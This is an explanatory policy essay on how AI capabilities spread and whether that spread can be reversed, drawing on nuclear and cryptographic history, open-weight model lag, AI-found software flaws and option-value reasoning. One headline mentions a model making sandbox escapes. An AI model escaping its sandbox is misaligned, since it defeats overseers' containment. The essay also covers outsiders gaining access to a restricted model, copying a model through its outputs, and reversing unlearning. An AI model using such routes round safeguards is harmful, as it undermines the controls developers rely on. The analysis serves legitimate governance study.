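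Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, said in May that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he complained that duplicate reports had made the private security list almost unmanageable, and the project's new guidance said that several researchers often found the same flaw on the same day. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now gives the use of AI tools as a possible reason to treat a flaw as public.

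Not everyone sees so many duplicates. In another message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), someone who had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project wrote that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. Some experimental evidence also suggests that AI searches can find different flaws. In a test described by PentesterLab (2026), Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their work found surprisingly few of the same flaws as agents that each had a separate assignment. An attacker with an unusual method may therefore still find flaws that nobody else knows about.

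So far, the discovery of more software flaws has not made each one more likely to be used in an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that in the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. But the count covers only published flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, and only 126 of them had received a public entry.

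Bagnall also gives a reason to keep some coordination. AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a published repair, so it matters more that everyone installs the repair at the same time. Keeping a flaw secret briefly can still help if developers use that time to prepare the repair for all the affected systems.

Nobody seems to have repeated the RAND study with exploits from 2026, so there is no new figure for their average life. The old average of 6.9 years is probably much too long for any flaw that a widely available model can find, but it may be closer to the truth for flaws that require unusual skill or equipment to discover.

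### From closed models to open weights

For AI models, researchers most often measure diffusion lag as the time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one. They compare the dates on which open and closed models first reached a given score on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that open models had lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it combined many tests into one index and estimated an average lag of about three months. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute used outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months.

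The gap still seemed to be a matter of months in late 2026. The Reuters report on the pause in cryptography research mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. However, these estimates compare countries, and the report did not explain how they were made.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. A developer can train a model on problems like those in well-known tests, which raises its score more than its general ability. Tests that developers have not seen may therefore show a longer lag. An average can also hide differences between skills, and the dangerous skills matter most here. On biology, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b almost matched the company's own closed frontier model, but a comparison within one company is weak evidence of how long a competitor would need.

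These estimates also count the lag from a closed model's public release, but a company may have used the model privately for months before that, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the unreleased models that found weaknesses in cryptography. If a company keeps a model private for four months and an open-weight model matches it five months after release, the lag from first possession is nine months. Defenders could use all nine months only if the company told them what the model could do before releasing it.

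A criminal who downloads one of the largest open-weight models must also buy or rent expensive computers to run it. This obstacle does not last long either. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of less than a year earlier. That delay is shorter than the couple of years Toner estimated for a laptop, although small models may do well on tests and still be less reliable in long tasks.

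### Why some delays last years and others hours

The table compares these delays with three from nuclear and cryptographic history. The starting and ending points differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

| Case | Starting point | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | First American test | First Soviet test | 4.1 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | First American two-stage test | Tests by four other states | 3.1 to 15.8 years |
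| Public-key cryptography | Secret discoveries at GCHQ | Publication by outsiders | About 2 to 6.8 years |
| Wartime patents | Secrecy order | Government lifts the order | Up to about 5 years |
| National nuclear projects | Decision to build a bomb | First bomb | 3 to 29 years, with seven projects unsuccessful |
| RAND's secret exploits | First discovery | Public disclosure | 6.9 years on average |
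| Flaws reported before AI tools | First report | Second report, if any | Usually under a month |
| Linux flaws found with AI | First report | Second report, if any | Often the same day |
| Open-weight models | Release of the best closed model | Open model with equal scores | About 3 to 8 months in 2025 estimates |

The measured delay can vary considerably with the starting point. North Korea took 29 years to build a bomb after it decided to try, but tested one successfully 64 years after the first American test. It was not trying for much of the longer period. The 64 years are the diffusion lag, but the 29 years are a better guide to how difficult the work was.

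Nuclear weapons spread slowly because building them takes materials and facilities as well as knowledge. The Soviet Union had a stolen design and still needed years to find uranium and build reactors. This also limits how much a leak can help a second country, since it cannot use the reactors that the first one built.

The outsiders who discovered public-key cryptography needed almost no equipment, yet they took about as long as the Soviet Union took to build its bomb. They had to think of the problem and then solve it, and for several years few people were trying. A leak would have shortened their delay far more than it shortened the Soviet one. Any mathematician who read a copy of Clifford Cocks's method would have had the solution at once, whereas espionage probably saved the Soviet Union only one or two years.

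The number of searchers also helps explain the change in software. An exploit could stay secret for years when few people had the skill and patience to find the same flaw. With AI, many more people can search, and some of them run the same model on the same code. Better security at one company doesn't prevent people elsewhere from finding the flaw independently.

Ease of copying determines how quickly a capability spreads after the first outsider has it. France still needed almost 13 years to develop a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet Union had one. But when a company releases a model's weights openly, people around the world can download them the same day. The delay for everyone else then depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its weights. Only a few companies have the computing power and skilled staff to train such a model, so the lag could grow if they stopped releasing their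 best ones.

A lag of three to eight months gives some defenders enough time and others far too little. Developers can often repair a software flaw within weeks. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the first vaccine doses were ready after about six months. Britain expects that replacing the encryption in its most important computer systems will take until the end of 2030.

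## Whether help from AI models can be taken back

People can get up to three things from a company's AI model: access to the model, which usually runs on computers the company owns or rents; the weights, if the company publishes them or somebody steals them; and results, such as answers they have read, programs they have saved and skills they have practised. The company can end access whenever it likes, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded or results they already have.

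### Access, weights and results

A company that hosts a model can close a user's account, refuse certain questions or switch the model off. Users keep what they have already learned but can't learn any more from the model. Losing access could matter a great deal in a long project. The novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial worked for eight weeks, and anyone who lost access to the models after three weeks would have had to deal with any later failures without them.

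The best-known loss of model weights happened in 2023. In February, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it sent only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone asked Meta to add it to the project's web page. People shared the files as torrents, which let everyone who downloads a file also pass it on. Meta sent copyright notices to some websites that helped people get the weights, but a torrent has no single owner who can take it down.

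*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces a letter in which the two senators warned that such models "will always be available to bad actors". They were right that the leaked files could not be recalled, but the files mattered less after July 2023, when Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. No public evidence links the leak to a major attack, probably because the models of early 2023 could do little that was dangerous.

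Hosting a model doesn't fully contain its abilities either. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA. They trained it on 52,000 examples, collected for a few hundred dollars from the answers of a model that OpenAI hosted. Alpaca gave false and troubling answers, and because Stanford hosted it, the researchers could take it offline within days. But they had already published the examples, and other people used them to build similar chatbots. Nobody could withdraw the weights that now had some of the OpenAI model's ability, even though OpenAI had kept control of its own weights.

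### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them largely by itself. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison, a programmer who was not among the partners, thought restricting access was a reasonable trade-off to give defenders extra time.

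Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group gained access to the model on the day it was announced, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly still had access two weeks later but had not used it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, said that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also assumed that China had it by then, but offered no evidence. The group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out once it found them, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

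The public got a restricted version on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the new version for approved users, but passed risky questions about computer security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It did the same with some requests that might help people copy its abilities into another model, as the Stanford researchers had done with an OpenAI model. After two months, Anthropic had stopped restricting most of a Mythos-class model's abilities but still restricted the ones that worried it most.

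In August, about four months after Mythos Preview was announced, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can also build complete attacks by itself and that its safeguards are weak. It may be somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview, since Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

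Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions helped and that a competitor's model is dangerous. The figure counts flaws that defenders found, but users are safe from a flaw only after it has been repaired and the repair has reached their computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks from repairs that a browser maker had published but not yet delivered to users.

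*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had become public in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would accelerate existing trouble rather than cause a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious flaws and reported break-ins followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

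His comparison has a weakness, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months using a similar model to look for flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done any of that work. The mild effects in September are consistent with both his view that the danger was exaggerated and the view that the head start worked.

### Why weights do not fade

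When the people who made Fogbank retired, their skill went with them, and Lockheed seems to have lost more than a third of its experience in a year. Model weights do not lose performance in this way. Someone can leave the file on a disk for ten years, then load it on a suitable computer and get the same performance, without anyone having to practise or train a successor. A popular open-weight model also has thousands of holders, and the file contains the complete model, so most of the conditions under which organisations lose knowledge are missing.

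The owner of a copied file still needs expensive hardware to run the largest models, although that obstacle shrinks as computing becomes cheaper.

Newer models also overtake old ones. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another release on November 10, seven months after Mythos Preview. A thief who had copied the weights in April would by then have had a model several versions behind. In computer security this reduces the danger, because defenders can use the newer model to find and repair the flaws the old one could exploit. But a better model does not make an older model's advice about a virus less useful. If nobody has developed a vaccine or a treatment, a model that could help someone cause an epidemic in 2026 could still do so in 2036.

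Even if a developer could delete every copy of a model, someone else could eventually train an equivalent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years.

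The cost of training a model with a given level of ability has fallen by roughly a factor of four each year. At this rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $25 million in a year, about $6 million in two years and $1.6 million in three. The trend may not continue, but it suggests that even recalling every copy of a model's weights would only delay the spread of an ability.

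### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering worrying documents out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological threats. The models did about as badly as guessing on questions about the missing subjects, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also withstood much longer attempts to teach them the missing knowledge than did models whose developers had tried to remove it after training.

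Filtering was less effective in an experiment that Anthropic described the same month, reducing a model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third. The two results are hard to compare because the tests and filters differed, but Anthropic's suggests that a filter can miss a lot.

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues mentioned it as a safeguard that was harder to undo than most. But in 2025 Zora Che and colleagues found that a small amount of further training could reverse the best unlearning methods of the time, which suggests that those methods had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* that December, Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a model so that dangerous knowledge collected in one part of its weights, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took about seven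 times as much training as with an earlier unlearning method. But they used very small models, and a determined person could still restore the knowledge.

Filtering and unlearning work best on facts from a narrow subject. They are much less useful for removing skill at attacking computers, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to its general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer could hardly remove that ability without making the model useless to programmers. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use a dangerous document that someone gives it. Successful filtering also withholds the information from students and doctors.

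Both methods are forms of containment because they must be applied before a model is released. They do not affect models that people have already downloaded, and a single developer who does not filter can undo much of the benefit.

### The case for treating uplift as irreversible

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an influential version of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Once a company has published a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and if testers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the developer cannot correct the mistake. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had brought large benefits, but thought the risk would be too great for some future models. They recommended giving access in stages and looking for other ways to share the benefits. The *International AI Safety Report* found no way to roll back every copy, which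 supports their factual premise.

A hosted model is easier to withdraw, but Ord (2022) doubts that a company could keep the ideas behind it secret. He studied how quickly Soviet spies obtained the atomic bomb project's main ideas and concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. He therefore argued that research on making AI safe cannot wait until powerful AI exists, because rivals would be too close behind.

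He also describes an attempted recall that backfired. The first version of the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb project, mistakenly included a sentence about a problem with reactors. Officials removed it from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two, and the deletion alerted them to the problem's importance.

Ideas are only part of a capability, though, as the four years between the American and Soviet tests showed. Ord also concedes that Soviet spies had unusual advantages, including many sympathisers abroad, and that only one country spied so successfully. But somebody who steals an AI model's weights gets a finished product, with no need to find uranium or build a reactor, so the theft could save a rival far more time than stealing a bomb design did.

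A released model may also become more dangerous later. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, a leaked one could continue to gain abilities. Even without self-improvement, people discover better ways to use and retrain old models, so even thorough testing before release only measures what people can do with a model at the time. Clymer and colleagues would therefore be cautious with the most dangerous abilities until there is evidence that society can withstand attacks.

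The best reply is that this evidence shows a release is permanent, but not how much harm it does. Withholding a model does not stop another company from training one, as Z.ai did within months of Mythos Preview. A policy meant to stop an ability from ever spreading has to work against every developer in every country, including those who will be able to train a model for a hundredth of the cost in a few years.

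### The case for treating uplift as a matter of speed

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large enough piece of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner thinks AI develops this way, although nuclear technology did not.

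The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could enforce it to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are a bottleneck for training the largest AI models, but controlling them does little to stop someone from copying a finished model.

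Bernardi and colleagues describe how people can reduce harm from an AI model without taking it back. They divide the path to harm into five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on models act on the first two steps, and what the paper calls adaptation acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make staff addresses harder to find, so that fewer emails arrive. It can train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person to approve access to sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, which makes whatever the criminal steals less useful.

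In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so the email system and its users are better placed to stop the fraud than the model's developer is. They prefer resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, partly because it also protects people against attackers who do not use AI. They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies.

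The weakest point of their approach is that people must build the defences in time. Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation window had opened, because AI was already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens. Her suggestions included better screening of DNA orders and vaccines that work against many viruses. But the American screening rule for DNA purchases by researchers with NIH money does not start until July 2027, about two years after she wrote. A broad new vaccine will probably take much longer.

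Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the more fundamental objection that some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. An attacker needs one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect billions of people against many possible ones. If so, faster defensive research will not let defenders catch up. Barnett and Scher would rather build the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, a far more ambitious form of containment than anyone achieved with nuclear secrets.

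The two camps are closer in practice than in their arguments. Toner approves of the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months before anyone publishes an equivalent. She also notes that when she asks people who call for nonproliferation what they want, many say a delay of a year or two. Her argument is only about people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that nobody controls.

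### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied decisions of this kind since 1974, when two papers independently set out the same idea. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop wilderness that it could not easily restore. In France, Claude Henry analysed what he called the "irreversibility effect". He counted a decision as irreversible if it greatly reduced people's choices for a long time, even if not permanently.

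Both papers concluded that waiting has a value of its own if a step is hard to undo and the decision-maker expects to learn more. A government that preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, after finding out how much people value the wilderness. If it builds now, it will find this out too late to preserve the land. Economists call the value of waiting "option value".

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose that a company puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20 percent. Releasing a harmless model would bring benefits worth 100, and releasing a dangerous one would do damage worth 300. On average, an immediate release is worth

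0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

This is positive, so a company that considered only today's averages would publish. Suppose that six more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to 90. The company could then publish the model only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72, on average. The table compares this with other possibilities.

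| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Publish now, with no way back | 20 |
| Wait six months, learn the answer, then decide | 72 |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | 12 |
| Release now, with the ability to withdraw after six months | 74 |

The last row assumes that a dangerous model would do damage worth 30 before the company withdrew it. Releasing early is then slightly better than waiting, because the company learns while people are already benefiting. This roughly describes a hosted model, but not published weights, which the company can't withdraw. Even a company that favours openness therefore has a good reason to host a new model for some time before publishing its weights.

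However, waiting is worth 72 only if nobody else publishes a similar model. If a competitor were certain to release an equally dangerous one within the six months, the damage would happen anyway, and the value of waiting would fall to 12. By this calculation, the company would then do better to publish now. This helps explain why competing companies find it hard to hold back even when each would like to.

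Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a model would have helped doctors save lives during the six months, releasing it later will not bring those patients back. Under the theory, the decision-maker should compare the value of learning with everything lost through the delay, so waiting is not always the right choice.

### The same release at two speeds

Option value concerns whether to release a model. Once a capability is going to spread, the important question is how long people will have to live with it before they have a defence. If defenders need *D* months to prepare and the adaptation window lasts *W* months, the period of exposure is

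*D* − *W*,

or zero if the defence is ready first.

Suppose a new capability requires defences that take 24 months to build, and defenders learn about it on the first day. If criminals gain the capability after 3 months, the world is exposed for 21 months. If they gain it after 18 months, the world is exposed for 6. Nobody ever takes the knowledge back in either case, but the exposure is 3.5 times as long in the first, and if attacks happen at a steady rate, there will be 3.5 times as many of them.

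A policy that treated both releases simply as "irreversible" would not account for this difference, or for the other way to shorten the exposure, which is to help defenders finish sooner. If the capability still spreads in 3 months but defenders finish in 9, the exposure is again 6 months. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to slow the spread by restricting the model and to speed up defenders by giving them early access.

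A delay loses most of its value if defenders do not know about the capability. If a company keeps the model secret from everyone for 15 of the 18 months, defenders have only 3 months before it spreads, and the exposure is back to 21 months.

The calculation assumes that the defence works completely on the day it is ready, which is rarely true. When people replace a broken cipher, for instance, some systems switch within months and others take years. The number of attackers may also grow over time, which would make later months of exposure worse than early ones.

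### When delay buys nothing

If no defence is coming, *D* is infinite, and the exposure is infinite too, however long the delay. A 15-month delay still gives people 15 months of safety, which is worth having, but the danger afterwards is the same. The four years of American nuclear monopoly, for example, produced neither a defence nor an agreement. A delay can be just as unproductive when a defence is possible but nobody funds it.

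Delay can also fail when one early user is enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case the number of attacks matters less than the chance of at least one. If capable people attempt such an attack at an average rate of *a* per year, each attempt succeeds, and the exposure lasts *t* years, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 − exp(−*at*).

If there is one attempt every ten years on average, an exposure of 21 months carries a 16 percent risk of catastrophe and an exposure of 6 months carries about 5 percent, so the delay removes more than two-thirds of the danger. But if there are five attempts a year, the risk is over 99.9 percent for 21 months and still 92 percent for 6 months. The same delay then makes little difference because an attacker is almost certain to act before the defence is ready.

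Nobody knows the true rate of the worst biological attacks, but cheaper laboratory work and better AI advice could raise it. If the rate became high, shortening the period of exposure by a few months would not be enough. Governments would have to keep the capability from nearly everyone until a defence existed, or control materials and equipment so tightly that people with the knowledge could not use it.
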